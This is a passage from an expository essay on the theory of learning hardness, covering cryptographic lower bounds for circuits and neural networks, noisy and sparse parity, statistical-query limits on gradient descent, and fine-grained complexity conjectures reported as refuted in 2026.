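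Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov used the same method for intersections of halfspaces. A halfspace is a rule that outputs 1 when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold, and an intersection outputs 1 when several halfspaces all do. For any constant ε > 0, intersections of n^ε halfspaces are hard to learn if a problem about lattices is hard. A lattice is the set of all points formed by adding whole-number multiples of some given vectors, and the problem is to find its shortest nonzero vector, at least approximately. This is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient method in hundreds of dimensions. The theorem also covers neural networks with a single hidden layer of threshold units, because one more threshold unit can check whether all the halfspaces output 1.

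Even very short formulas can be hard to learn. Rules that join a fixed number of conjunctions with OR have efficient improper learners. But in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014) showed that no such learner exists once the number of conjunctions grows faster than log n, assuming that no efficient algorithm can certify that typical large random sets of logical constraints contradict one another. They add that for classes that are hard in this way, random guessing is essentially the best an efficient learner can do. Daniely and Vardi later proved, under a different assumption, that learning is hard whenever the number of conjunctions keeps growing with n, however slowly.

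For uniformly random inputs, the results depend on the type of gate. Servedio reports a result of Moni Naor and Omer Reingold about circuits of majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. If factoring is hard, such circuits can compute pseudorandom functions at a depth of only five gates, so no efficient learner can learn them, even if it chooses its own inputs. But circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates at any constant depth can be learned from random inputs in quasi-polynomial time, such as n^(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than 2^n.

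### Shallow neural networks

Researchers then studied networks of ReLU units, the kind that people train. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. Each input coordinate is an independent draw from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, so the inputs contain no planted code.

Daniely and Vardi begin with a local pseudorandom generator, in which each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits. In one candidate, each output bit is the parity of a few seed bits, flipped if most of another few are 1. In the corresponding learning problem, each input specifies which seed bits to use and in what order, the label is the resulting output bit, and the seed is the hidden target. A learner that predicted the labels of new inputs would distinguish the generator's output from random bits.

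This gives a hard function f of bits, while the network must take Gaussian numbers. The sign of a Gaussian number is a random bit, so the network could convert each coordinate to its sign and then compute f. But a ReLU network is continuous and cannot jump from 0 to 1 at zero. Daniely and Vardi therefore add a penalty that is large whenever a coordinate z is too close to zero:

output = ReLU(f(approximate signs of z) − penalty(z)).

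Near zero, where the approximate signs are wrong, the penalty pushes the output down to 0. Elsewhere the output is f. Anyone with examples of f can turn them into examples of the network by attaching random Gaussian magnitudes to the bits and applying the formula, so an algorithm that learns such networks would also learn f. Daniely and Vardi call these networks depth-3, while later papers describe them as having three hidden layers.

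Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, found a conversion that uses one layer fewer. Their hard function is based on a problem called learning with rounding, in which the secret is a list of whole numbers. Each label is computed by multiplying the secret, entry by entry, by a random input list, adding the products, taking the remainder on division by q, and rounding it. For example, if q is 16, the secret is (3, 5) and the input is (7, 2), then the sum is 3×7 + 5×2 = 31 and the remainder is 15. If rounding keeps only which quarter of the range 0 to 15 the remainder is in, and the quarters are numbered from 0, the label is 3. With exact remainders, a learner could usually recover the secret by solving simultaneous equations, but rounding removes the information this requires. The labels are noise-free because the same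 input always produces the same label.

Chen and colleagues also considered a learner that can ask for the network's output on any input it chooses, as someone trying to copy a commercial model might. Efficient methods of this kind exist for networks with one hidden layer. Chen and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there is some larger constant number of layers for which no efficient method works.

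They left open the case of one hidden layer without such queries. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) settled it for labels with a small amount of Gaussian noise. An efficient learner that did even slightly better than always predicting the average label would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for estimating the length of the shortest vector in any lattice to within a polynomial factor. The result holds even if the width of the hidden layer grows only slightly faster than √(d log d), where d is the number of input coordinates. The proof uses functions that rise and fall periodically along a secret direction.

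The noise matters because some algorithms recover hidden structure by using the exact digits of noiseless labels, and they fail when the labels are slightly off. Li and colleagues could not rule out such an algorithm that works when the noise is exponentially small. They doubt it would have practical value, since real data always contain some noise.

*Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) proves a stronger hardness result for noiseless networks with two hidden layers. Earlier proofs linking the learning-with-rounding problem to lattice problems needed either very large values of q or a limit on the number of examples, fixed in advance. Qian rounds a whole block of sums together and uses their total modulo q as the label. One fixed choice of parameters then works for any polynomial number of examples, and a learner would have to solve the hardest instances of lattice problems. The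 theorem covers quantum learners that return ordinary programs. The inputs are uniform on a finite grid instead of Gaussian. Qian has checked the main theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

| Result | What the learner must learn | Inputs | Noise in labels | Problem assumed to be hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Valiant | Boolean formulas, finite automata | Encrypted messages | None | Breaking RSA, factoring and related problems |
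| Klivans and Sherstov | Intersections of n^ε halfspaces | Encrypted messages | None | Approximate shortest lattice vector |
| Daniely and Vardi | ReLU networks, three hidden layers | Gaussian | None | Telling a local generator's output from random bits |
| Chen and colleagues | ReLU networks, two hidden layers | Gaussian | None | Learning with rounding |
| Li and colleagues | ReLU networks, one hidden layer | Gaussian | Small, Gaussian | Approximate shortest lattice vector, for quantum computers |
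| Qian | ReLU networks, two hidden layers | Uniform on a grid | None | General lattice problems, for quantum computers |

A single neuron can be learned efficiently from Gaussian inputs. But *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* shows that a neuron becomes as hard to learn as any small circuit if it runs many times, taking its own earlier outputs as input, and the learner sees only the original input and the final answer. This result assumes only that one-way functions exist.

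### Worst cases and natural data

Few people want a network that imitates a cipher. A class counts as hard to learn if some of its members are hard, and those members may not include the tasks that matter in practice. Zhao makes this point about Klivans and Sherstov's theorem, whose inputs are encrypted random messages. Images and language may have structure that such messages lack, such as smoothness or parts that combine in regular ways.

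The later theorems partly answer this. They hold for Gaussian and uniform inputs, so the difficulty does not require unusual inputs such as encrypted messages. It is also not limited to a few unlucky keys, because a learner that succeeded on even a modest fraction of the keys would break a pseudorandom function. But someone still has to build the target around a secret, and none of the theorems shows that such targets arise naturally.

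Natural inputs may be easier because they vary in only a few ways, but this property alone is not enough to make networks learnable. According to the manifold hypothesis, data with many coordinates lie on or near a smooth surface of much lower dimension. Photographs of a face from different angles, for instance, form a tiny part of the set of all possible images. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Kiani, Wang and Weber, 2024) shows that learning can still be hard by constructing a smooth, one-dimensional curve that winds through an exponential number of the corners of an n-dimensional cube. Points on the curve behave much like random strings of bits, so the old hardness proofs apply again, for networks with a single hidden layer.

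Limiting how sharply the surface bends helps only if the limit is strict. Kiani and colleagues measure this by the reach, the largest distance from the surface within which every point has a single nearest point on it. Hard cases exist if the reach grows more slowly than √n by at least a fixed power of n. If it grows faster than √n, the surface is small enough that a polynomial number of samples covers nearly all of it. A learner can then predict a new point's label from the nearest example, because the output of a constant-depth network with moderate weights cannot change much over a short distance.

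Their experiments matched the theory. With inputs from a ten-dimensional sphere, 1,000 training examples gave a low error however many coordinates the surrounding space had. With inputs from the winding curve, training worked only when the space had few coordinates, even though the learner received new examples at every step.

Real images probably fall between these cases. Kiani and colleagues estimated that pictures of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, vary in 66 to 120 dimensions depending on the digit, and that pictures of clothing vary in 125 to 596. The number of samples needed to cover a surface grows roughly as (1/r)^d, where d is the surface's dimension and r is the permitted distance to the nearest sample. Even for d = 66 and r = 1/2, that is about 7 × 10^19 samples, while the standard collection of handwritten digits has 70,000. Networks still learn to read these digits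 very well, so something other than dense coverage must make the task easy, and these theorems do not identify it.

The success of machine learning is good evidence that many natural tasks are not like ciphers. It is weaker evidence about valuable tasks as a whole, because people mostly hear about the ones where training worked. If the encryption is secure, reading other people's encrypted messages is one valuable task that no efficient method can learn.

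### The unproved assumptions

Nobody has proven that one-way functions exist. They do not exist if P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Checking that a small circuit fits the examples is easy, so if P = NP, finding one would be easy too, and the sample bound would guarantee that it predicts well. A proof that small circuits are hard to learn would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, which is a famous open problem. But P ≠ NP would probably not be enough to prove the theorems above. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz think it unlikely that anyone could derive the hardness of learning from P ≠ NP alone without a dramatic breakthrough.

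Learning and cryptography are also linked in the opposite direction. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, if even a somewhat weaker form of one-way function did not exist, then for any efficient way of generating target circuits and inputs, some efficient learner would predict a typical target at least slightly better than chance.

The assumptions are not equally secure. A large quantum computer could factor efficiently, so the theorems that assume factoring is hard do not apply to quantum learners. The lattice assumptions still appear to hold against quantum computers, though AI systems have recently made progress on certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, describes a quasi-polynomial quantum attack on these lattices. Anthropic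 found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the case for those systems. The theorems of Li and colleagues and of Qian concern lattices in general, so the attack does not weaken them. An earlier theorem that Qian mentions, on quantum learners and shallow threshold circuits, is more exposed because it assumes that a structured lattice problem is hard.

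In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly reported that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice results and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. They did not name the schemes, so it is not yet public whether the problems that Kearns and Valiant relied on are affected.

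## When trying every candidate is the best possible method

In the cryptographic theorems, a problem is hard if no method solves it in polynomial time. A hard problem need not be irreducible, because a method can be slower than polynomial and still far faster than brute force. For example, when n = 100, a method that takes 2^√n steps finishes in 1,024 steps, while brute force would try 2^100 candidates.

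### Parity with wrong labels

Suppose the target is a parity function on n bits, the inputs are random, and each label is wrong with some probability η below 1/2. The learner has to find the hidden set of bits whose parity the function computes.

If every label is correct, the learner can make a new valid example from two others by adding their inputs bit by bit modulo 2 and adding their labels the same way. For example, 0110 with label 1 and 0011 with label 0 give 0101 with label 1. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, combines examples like this until it has isolated every bit.

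Wrong labels spoil the method because errors build up. A sum of s examples has the right label with probability

1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2η)^s.

At a noise rate of η = 1/4, the label is correct with probability 75% for one example, 62.5% for a sum of two and 50.2% for a sum of eight. Gaussian elimination on 100 bits may add 100 examples together, which leaves an advantage over chance of about 4 × 10^−31. A brute-force learner avoids sums by testing all 2^100 parity functions on several hundred examples and keeping the one with the fewest errors.

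Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, found a method between these two. It uses far more examples than necessary, so that it can pick ones that cancel in large blocks. For 100 bits it could work like this:

1. Divide each input into four blocks of 25 bits, and draw 4 × 2^25 examples, about 134 million.
2. Group the examples that have the same last block. In each group, add one member to all the others and discard it. The last block of every remaining input is now zero.
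3. Do the same for the third block and then the second. Each remaining input is a sum of eight original examples, with zeros everywhere outside the first block.
4. Look for the input 1000…0, which turns up about 63% of the time. Its label is a vote on whether the first bit is in the hidden set.
5. Repeat with new examples until there are enough votes for a reliable majority, and treat the other bits in the same way.

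With η = 1/4, each vote is right 50.2% of the time, so the learner needs about a million votes for each bit. That comes to roughly 7 × 10^16 additions, compared with 10^30 candidates. In general, the method takes 2^O(n/log n) steps, where the O stands for a constant factor in the exponent. This still grows faster than any polynomial. The method also needs about as many examples as steps, so it saves time by using much more data.

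The problem can also be hard without requiring brute force when the hidden set contains only k of the n bits, which leaves roughly n^k candidates. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that the best algorithm takes n^(ck) steps for some c below 1. The standard conjecture is only that the exponent must grow in proportion to k, so a method could beat brute force by a wide margin without contradicting it.

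### Running every program at once

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search procedure that is as fast as any other up to a constant factor. It applies to problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as finding a circuit of at most 1,000 gates that fits a set of examples. The procedure runs all possible programs in parallel and gives the shorter ones more time:

1. In round i, take every program p whose length |p| is at most i bits.
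2. Run p for 2^(i − |p|) steps.
3. Check whatever it outputs. Stop if the answer is correct, and otherwise go on to round i + 1.

The programs are written in a language where no program is the beginning of another. This keeps the sum of all the shares 2^(−|p|) at or below 1, so round i takes at most 2^i steps. Now suppose that some program of length l finds and checks a solution in t steps. It has enough time once 2^(i − l) is at least t. Adding up the rounds until then gives a total of less than

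4 × 2^l × t

steps, apart from the overhead of switching between programs. The factor 4 × 2^l depends on the length of the program but not on the size of the problem.

Even a brilliant new method for finding circuits would be faster than Levin's procedure by at most a constant factor. But if the method takes 1,000 bits to write down, about as much as 125 characters of text, that factor is about 4 × 10^301. If P = NP, Levin's procedure already finds solutions to every NP problem in polynomial time, but a constant that large would make it too slow for anyone to notice.

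The procedure is a brute-force search over methods instead of answers. It does not help us decide whether a particular search is irreducible, because its running time depends on the best program, which nobody knows.

### The smallest circuit for a truth table

The minimum circuit size problem is an exact version of "find the smallest program". Given a number s and a truth table, which lists a function's output for each of its 2^n n-bit inputs, the problem is to decide whether a circuit with at most s gates computes the function. For the parity of three bits, the table is 01101001, and the answer for s = 8 is yes, since the circuit given earlier has eight gates. The answer for s = 7 is no, because N. P. Red'kin proved in 1973 that the parity of n bits needs 4(n − 1) AND, OR and NOT gates, which is eight for n = 3.

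Anyone can check a proposed circuit against the table row by row, so the problem is in NP. It may also be NP-hard, in which case an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (2025) treats that as an open question, but notes that a version with blanks in the table is NP-hard under randomized reductions.

The version with blanks is closer to learning, because a learner has labels for only some of the inputs. In *NP-hardness of learning programs and partial MCSP* (2022), Shuichi Hirahara proved that this version is NP-hard. He also showed that it is NP-hard to find a program that fits given examples and is not much longer than the shortest one that does. This result is stronger than the older ones on proper learning because the learner may use any kind of program. But it covers only programs close to the shortest length,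 and an improper learner may return something much larger. The hard cases are also specially constructed, and an NP-hard problem can still have methods far faster than brute force.

A proof that a class of circuits is weak can make the class easier to learn. Many such proofs contain an efficient test that takes a truth table as input, accepts a good share of random functions and rejects every function that a small circuit of the class can compute. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich called these proofs natural. In *Learning algorithms from natural proofs* (2016), Marco Carmosino and colleagues turned the test into a learner. The learner queries the target function on chosen inputs and uses the answers to build other truth tables, all of which have small circuits if the target has one. Because the test can distinguish these tables from random ones, the learner can use it to construct a predictor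 of the target.

This gave a quasi-polynomial learner on uniformly random inputs for constant-depth circuits that can also count modulo a fixed prime. A similar learner for general circuits would break every pseudorandom function. So if pseudorandom functions exist, nobody can use a natural proof to show that small general circuits are weak, and proving that learning them requires exhaustive search would take a different kind of proof.

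### The conjectures that fell in 2026

Without proofs, researchers relied on conjectures that known methods were nearly optimal, including several about plain enumeration. The Exact Triangle problem, for example, is to decide whether a network of n points, with a whole number on each link, contains three points, all linked to each other, whose links add up to zero. Trying all triples takes about n³ steps. In *Beating Trivial Time for Tricky Triangle Tasks* (June 2026), Pant and Williams still described this enumeration as optimal, up to the exponent, if a popular conjecture held.

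That conjecture was about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes n² steps, and the conjecture was that no method could lower the exponent. A similar conjecture covered all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, for which the standard exponent is 3. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both conjectures in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, using an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered.

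| Problem | Old exponent | New exponent | Input size at which the steps halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | 2 | 1.9992 | about 10^376 |
| All-pairs shortest paths | 3 | 2.9995 | about 10^602 |
| Exact Triangle | 3 | 2.9983 | about 10^177 |

The last column ignores constant factors, which would probably make the sizes even larger. No computer will ever hold inputs this large, so the new algorithms have no practical use as they stand. They do prove that the old exponents can be lowered, but how much lower they can go is unknown.

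Claude's algorithm multiplies two thin tables of numbers but computes only the entries it needs. It follows a fast method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 for computing the whole product, but leaves out the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. The algorithm also speeds up 3SUM and APSP, because researchers had already shown how to translate those problems into this multiplication problem. They had done so to argue that the multiplication problem must be hard.

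Later in October, both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT. An input to 3-SAT is a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements to hold, such as "x1 is true, x4 is false or x7 is true". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the n variables satisfies them all. Brute force tries 2^n assignments. ETH said that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above 0. A stronger hypothesis, SETH, came close to calling brute force optimal: as the conditions get longer, the best possible c approaches 1. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Bill Gasarch, gives the new bound in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For conditions of any fixed length, the number of steps is at most a polynomial times

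2^O(n log log n/√log n).

The exponent now grows more slowly than n, so both hypotheses are false. If the hidden constant were 1, n would have to reach 2^256, or about 10^77, before the exponent dropped to half of n. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat the solvers in use today, which derive a new condition from each dead end.

According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal model found the core of the algorithm without human input. A month later, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published a self-contained 18-page refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), so a short proof had existed all along without anyone finding it.

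### How much to trust such conjectures

The main evidence for these conjectures was that many people had tried and failed to find better methods. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow granted that assumptions such as SETH might be false but thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove them soon. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried to speed up matrix multiplication in a similar way before Claude did, but they used different algebraic identities and did not succeed.

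There were also proofs that certain kinds of algorithm could not do better. For 3SUM, any method that only compares sums of three input numbers with zero needs about n² steps. These proofs remain correct, but they don't cover the new algorithm. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) describes a similar case for parity equations that each involve k of the n bits. One standard way to predict hardness is to check whether tests based on low-degree polynomials fail. By this criterion, the problem should be hard at any noise level when there are fewer than n^(k/2) equations. But when the noise is low enough, a simple method works with fewer. It keeps only the equations whose bits all belong to a small subset and applies Gaussian elimination to them.

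Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved the unique games conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch writes that it is the only one of his four favourite hardness assumptions to hold up; the others were 3SUM, APSP and ETH. He suggests replacing the refuted exponents with lower ones, such as 1.5 for 3SUM, but acknowledges that an AI system might beat those too.

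The three refuted hypotheses all said that a problem needs roughly as much time as known methods take. The cryptographic theorems about learning make a weaker assumption, that certain problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, and the October results do not contradict it. Results that assume ETH have lost their support, though their conclusions may still be true. One example is *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026), which concerns circuits without NOT gates and appeared in July, about three months before the refutation.

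Premise 1 can be true without irreducible search, because an algorithm that becomes useful at 10^376 inputs doesn't give developers a method that takes less computation than the search they actually run. But if a developer justifies using an opaque program by claiming that no better method could exist, the events of 2026 are a strong reason to doubt that claim.

### P versus NP in December 2026

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow published *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). He believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including neural networks with any possible weights, and he sees no good way to show this.

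Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, disagrees. In a post of 25 November 2026 on his blog *Shtetl-Optimized*, he wrote that he felt for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". OpenAI had just proved that the exponent for multiplying two n-by-n matrices is exactly 9/4, so no method can do better. Aaronson had not expected proving that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

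The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. A commenter on Fortnow's post objected that mathematicians eventually proved it, even though the proof had to rule out every other arrangement. Fortnow also admits that in 2022 he did not foresee that AI systems would be finding proofs within five years. These are reasons not to rely on his timescale, but Aaronson's expectation is also a feeling based on progress with other problems.

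Even a proof of P ≠ NP might not settle whether exhaustive search is the best possible method. In November 2026, AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, the version of the question for circuits that add and multiply numbers. According to Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof concerns the permanent, a sum of products taken from an n-by-n table. Circuits for it need to grow faster than any polynomial, with size 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), where Ω hides a constant factor. But with that constant set to 1, the bound is only about three million for n = 1,000, while the best known general method takes around 2^1000 steps. The theorem shows that the permanent is hard to compute, but leaves open whether a much faster method exists.

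### Running a program and finding one

Stephen Wolfram's term "computational irreducibility" describes a different situation, in which there is no way to learn a process's outcome with much less work than running it step by step. His best-known example is Rule 30, which updates a row of black and white cells, setting each cell's next colour based only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. When the row starts with a single black cell, that cell's sequence of colours looks random, and Wolfram suspects that no shortcut gives its colour after t steps.

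The rule here fits on one line, so nobody has to search for the program, but running it is difficult. With the safe, each try is quick, but there are a million combinations to search. A trained model could be hard to find without being hard to run, or the reverse.

Mathematicians can prove that some long computations have no shortcut. A 1965 theorem of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns implies that some problems solvable in n³ steps cannot be solved in n² steps, though the problems used in the proof are artificial. The proof is simple for a search that can only test one candidate at a time and get a yes or no. Each failure rules out only one candidate, so finding the right one among N takes (N + 1)/2 tries on average, whatever the method. This limit applies only to ordinary computers, since a quantum computer needs about √N tries.

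A learner is not restricted in this way because it can inspect its examples, and it may find structure that rules out many candidates at once, as the noisy parity algorithm does. No one has yet proved, for any natural learning task, that every method must search exhaustively.

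## Parity functions and what gradient descent has to search for

Gradient descent usually learns only from averages over the data, and one proof shows that on some problems, any method limited in this way must do something close to exhaustive search. The standard example is sparse parity. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a light bulb with n switches. Flipping any one of k switches always turns the bulb on or off, and the other switches do nothing. The learner sees random settings of all n switches, each with the state of the bulb, and has to find the k that matter. In terms of bits, the label is the parity of k unknown bits out of n.

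### Why near misses earn nothing

For n = 50, there are 19,600 possible sets of k = 3 bits and about 10^10 possible sets of k = 10 bits. Forty random examples are nearly always enough to identify the right set of 10.

The scores of wrong candidates don't help a learner find the correct set of bits, because they are all the same. Suppose the label is the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3. If the learner guesses the parity of bits 1 and 2, it is right when bit 3 is 0 and wrong when bit 3 is 1, so it is right on exactly half of all inputs. If it guesses the parity of bits 1, 2 and 4, it is right when bits 3 and 4 are equal, which is also half of all inputs. In general, two different parities disagree when an odd number of the bits that belong to only one of the two sets are 1, and this holds for exactly half of all inputs.

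A guess with two of the three bits right therefore scores the same as a guess with none right. A learner that receives only scores is like someone trying combinations on a safe, who gets no sign when two of the three numbers are correct.

### Learning from averages

In 1998 Michael Kearns published a model of learning in which the learner never sees individual examples. The learner chooses a function q of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and a tolerance τ. It receives some number within τ of the average of q over the whole distribution (Reyzin 2020, *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*). In one such statistical query, the learner might ask for the share of examples in which bit 7 and the label are both 1. Kearns wanted learners that could cope with errors in the data, and he showed how to convert any efficient statistical query learner into one that still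 works when a fixed share of the labels is wrong.

Parities are hard for these learners because different parities are uncorrelated. If we write 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, the parity of a set of bits is their product. The correlation of two functions is the average of their product, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. When the inputs are uniformly random, every query reduces to questions that do not involve the label and questions that measure the correlation between the label and a function h that the learner chooses.

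Uncorrelated functions are like perpendicular directions in space, and the correlations of h with them are like its components along those directions. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of these components add up to at most the squared length of h, which is at most 1. So h can have a correlation above τ in absolute value with at most 1/τ² parities. If the true answer is within τ of zero, the learner may receive a 0, which rules out only those parities. With τ = 0.1, each such reply rules out at most 100 candidates.

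The exact theorem, which Avrim Blum, Kearns and four colleagues proved in 1994, also covers functions that are slightly correlated. Suppose a class contains d functions, and the correlation between any two of them is at most 1/d. A learner whose tolerance is never finer than τ then needs at least

(dτ² − 1)/2

queries to find a predictor whose correlation with the target is at least τ. For parities of k bits out of n, d is the number of possible sets. With τ = 0.1, the learner needs at least 98 queries for three bits out of 50, and about 51 million for ten bits out of 50.

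Unlike the cryptographic theorems, this one needs no unproved assumption, because it depends on how much information the replies contain, not on how long the learner takes to use it. It is also nearly tight, since a learner can test each candidate with one query at a constant tolerance. For any fixed τ, enumeration is therefore within a constant factor of the fewest queries possible.

Many richer classes are also hard to learn because they contain parities. Reyzin shows that a decision tree with seven nodes can compute the parity of three bits, and that small automata can compute the parity of any set of bits. Chen and colleagues built parities into ReLU networks with two hidden layers and Gaussian inputs, and proved that a statistical query learner needs either more than polynomially many queries or an extremely fine tolerance, even though the labels contain no noise.

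### From queries to gradient descent

Each slope in a gradient is an average, over the examples, of a quantity computed from one example and the current weights. That makes it a statistical query, so one step of gradient descent on a network with r weights amounts to r queries. The tolerance, τ, covers every error in the slopes, whether from rounding, added noise or estimating the average from a finite sample. Estimating the average to within τ takes roughly 1/τ² examples.

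Edelman and colleagues turn the bound into a relation between four resources. For a network with r weights to learn every k-bit parity in T steps, with a probability of success above δ, it needs

r × T / τ² > (δ/2) × (number of possible sets).

The learner therefore needs a large network, many steps, a lot of data or a lot of luck. If 20 of 100 bits are relevant, there are about 5.4 × 10^20 possible sets. A network with 10,000 weights and slopes accurate to 0.01 would need about 2.7 trillion steps for success to be nearly certain. The proof assumes the most harmful errors in the slopes that the tolerance permits, and real errors may be less harmful.

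### Progress behind a flat curve

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) used gradient descent to train networks on small parity problems. They tried fifteen network designs, including networks with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 ReLU units, single neurons whose output oscillates as the input increases, and a design that multiplies k weighted sums together. The inputs had 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four affected the answer, and the networks received new examples at every step. With the best of four step sizes, each design solved each problem perfectly within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Transformers, the kind of network behind current chatbots, also learned the parities, but needed larger batches of examples.

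In almost every design, the error stayed near 50% for most of the run and then fell quickly to zero. A curve like this would fit blind sampling, in which the weights wander until they happen to hit a solution. Several of the measurements contradict that explanation:

- In a million runs of one problem, none finished much earlier than was typical. Blind sampling would sometimes succeed almost at once.
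- The time to success depended mostly on the initial random weights, and hardly at all on which examples followed.
- Making the network far wider, up to three million neurons, did not speed up learning in proportion, as extra independent guesses would have.

Barak and colleagues also tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This change grew steadily while the error was flat, and clearly faster than when the labels were pure noise.

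A small example shows where the progress comes from. Suppose the input is five bits, written as +1 and −1, the label is y = x1 × x2, and a single ReLU neuron adds up all five bits with weights of 1. If training rewards outputs that match the sign of the label, gradient descent changes weight i in proportion to the average of y × xi over all inputs, with 0 in place of y × xi when the sum of the bits is negative. For weight 1, y × x1 equals x2, because x1 × x1 is always 1. Inputs with a positive sum tend to have x2 = +1, so the average is positive, at 3/16. For weight 3, y × x3 is a product of three different bits, and its average is −1/16. Gradient descent therefore raises the weights of the two relevant bits and lowers the other three, even though a single neuron of this type cannot compute the parity.

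In general, the push on a relevant weight depends on a product of k − 1 bits, and the push on an irrelevant weight depends on a product of k + 1 bits, which is less correlated with the sign of the sum. Both correlations shrink quickly as n grows. With 51 bits, of which four matter, the pushes are about 0.0011 and 0.00007. A learner needs about 380,000 examples to bring the random error in its estimate down to the size of the larger push. Training accumulates this weak signal over many steps, and the prediction error falls only when the relevant weights have grown larger than all the others.

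So gradient descent saves little work compared with testing candidates one by one, even though it doesn't search that way. The largest problem in the main set of experiments, with four relevant bits out of 30, has only 27,405 candidates, and a short program could test them all on a few dozen examples almost instantly. For problems with more bits, the number of training steps also began to grow faster than the pattern in the small cases suggests.

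### Width as parallel search

Extra width helped little with unlimited new examples, but it matters much more when the learner must reuse a small dataset. Edelman and colleagues trained about 200,000 networks, with widths from 10 to 100,000 and datasets from 100 to a million examples. Wide networks learned parities from datasets on which narrow ones failed.

Their explanation is that some neurons start with useful connections by chance. Suppose each neuron initially connects to 10 of the 50 bits, and four bits matter. About one neuron in 1,100 connects to all four. For that neuron, the problem involves 10 bits instead of 50, so the signal is much stronger and learning takes far fewer examples. A network with several thousand neurons will probably contain a few like it, and training amplifies them. In this setting, the network's width lets it search many subsets of the input in parallel.

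When there was barely enough data, the networks often fitted every training example long before they could predict new ones, a delay known as grokking. Sparse parity has since become a test for training methods meant to shorten this delay, such as *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025).

The network that finds a parity can be much larger than one that computes it. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, compare the two sizes. Once someone knows which bits matter, a number of neurons proportional to k is enough, however large n is. To discover the bits, a network needs many neurons that compute genuinely different things, and near-duplicates count only once. For learners whose first layer cannot change while all the slopes read zero, Singh and colleagues prove that this effective width must be roughly

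n^(k−1) × τ²,

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Since τ² shrinks in proportion to the number of examples, half the width requires about twice the data. After training, most of this width has no further use. The bound comes from a simplified model of training, and their experiments support the predicted dependence on n, though real training departs from the ideal tradeoff.

### How faint the first signal is

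Parity is an extreme case because no subset of the bits except the full set correlates with the label. Most targets give some partial signal, and theorists measure how hard that signal is to find in two ways.

Leap complexity applies to functions of bits, which can be written as weighted sums of products of bits when the bits are +1 and −1. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any product adds to those before it, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The target x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 has a leap of 1, because each product adds one bit, while x1x2x3 alone has a leap of 3. Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz gave evidence in 2023 that the leap governs how long a network takes to learn a function of a few bits. By this measure, a sum of products can be easier to learn than one of those products alone.

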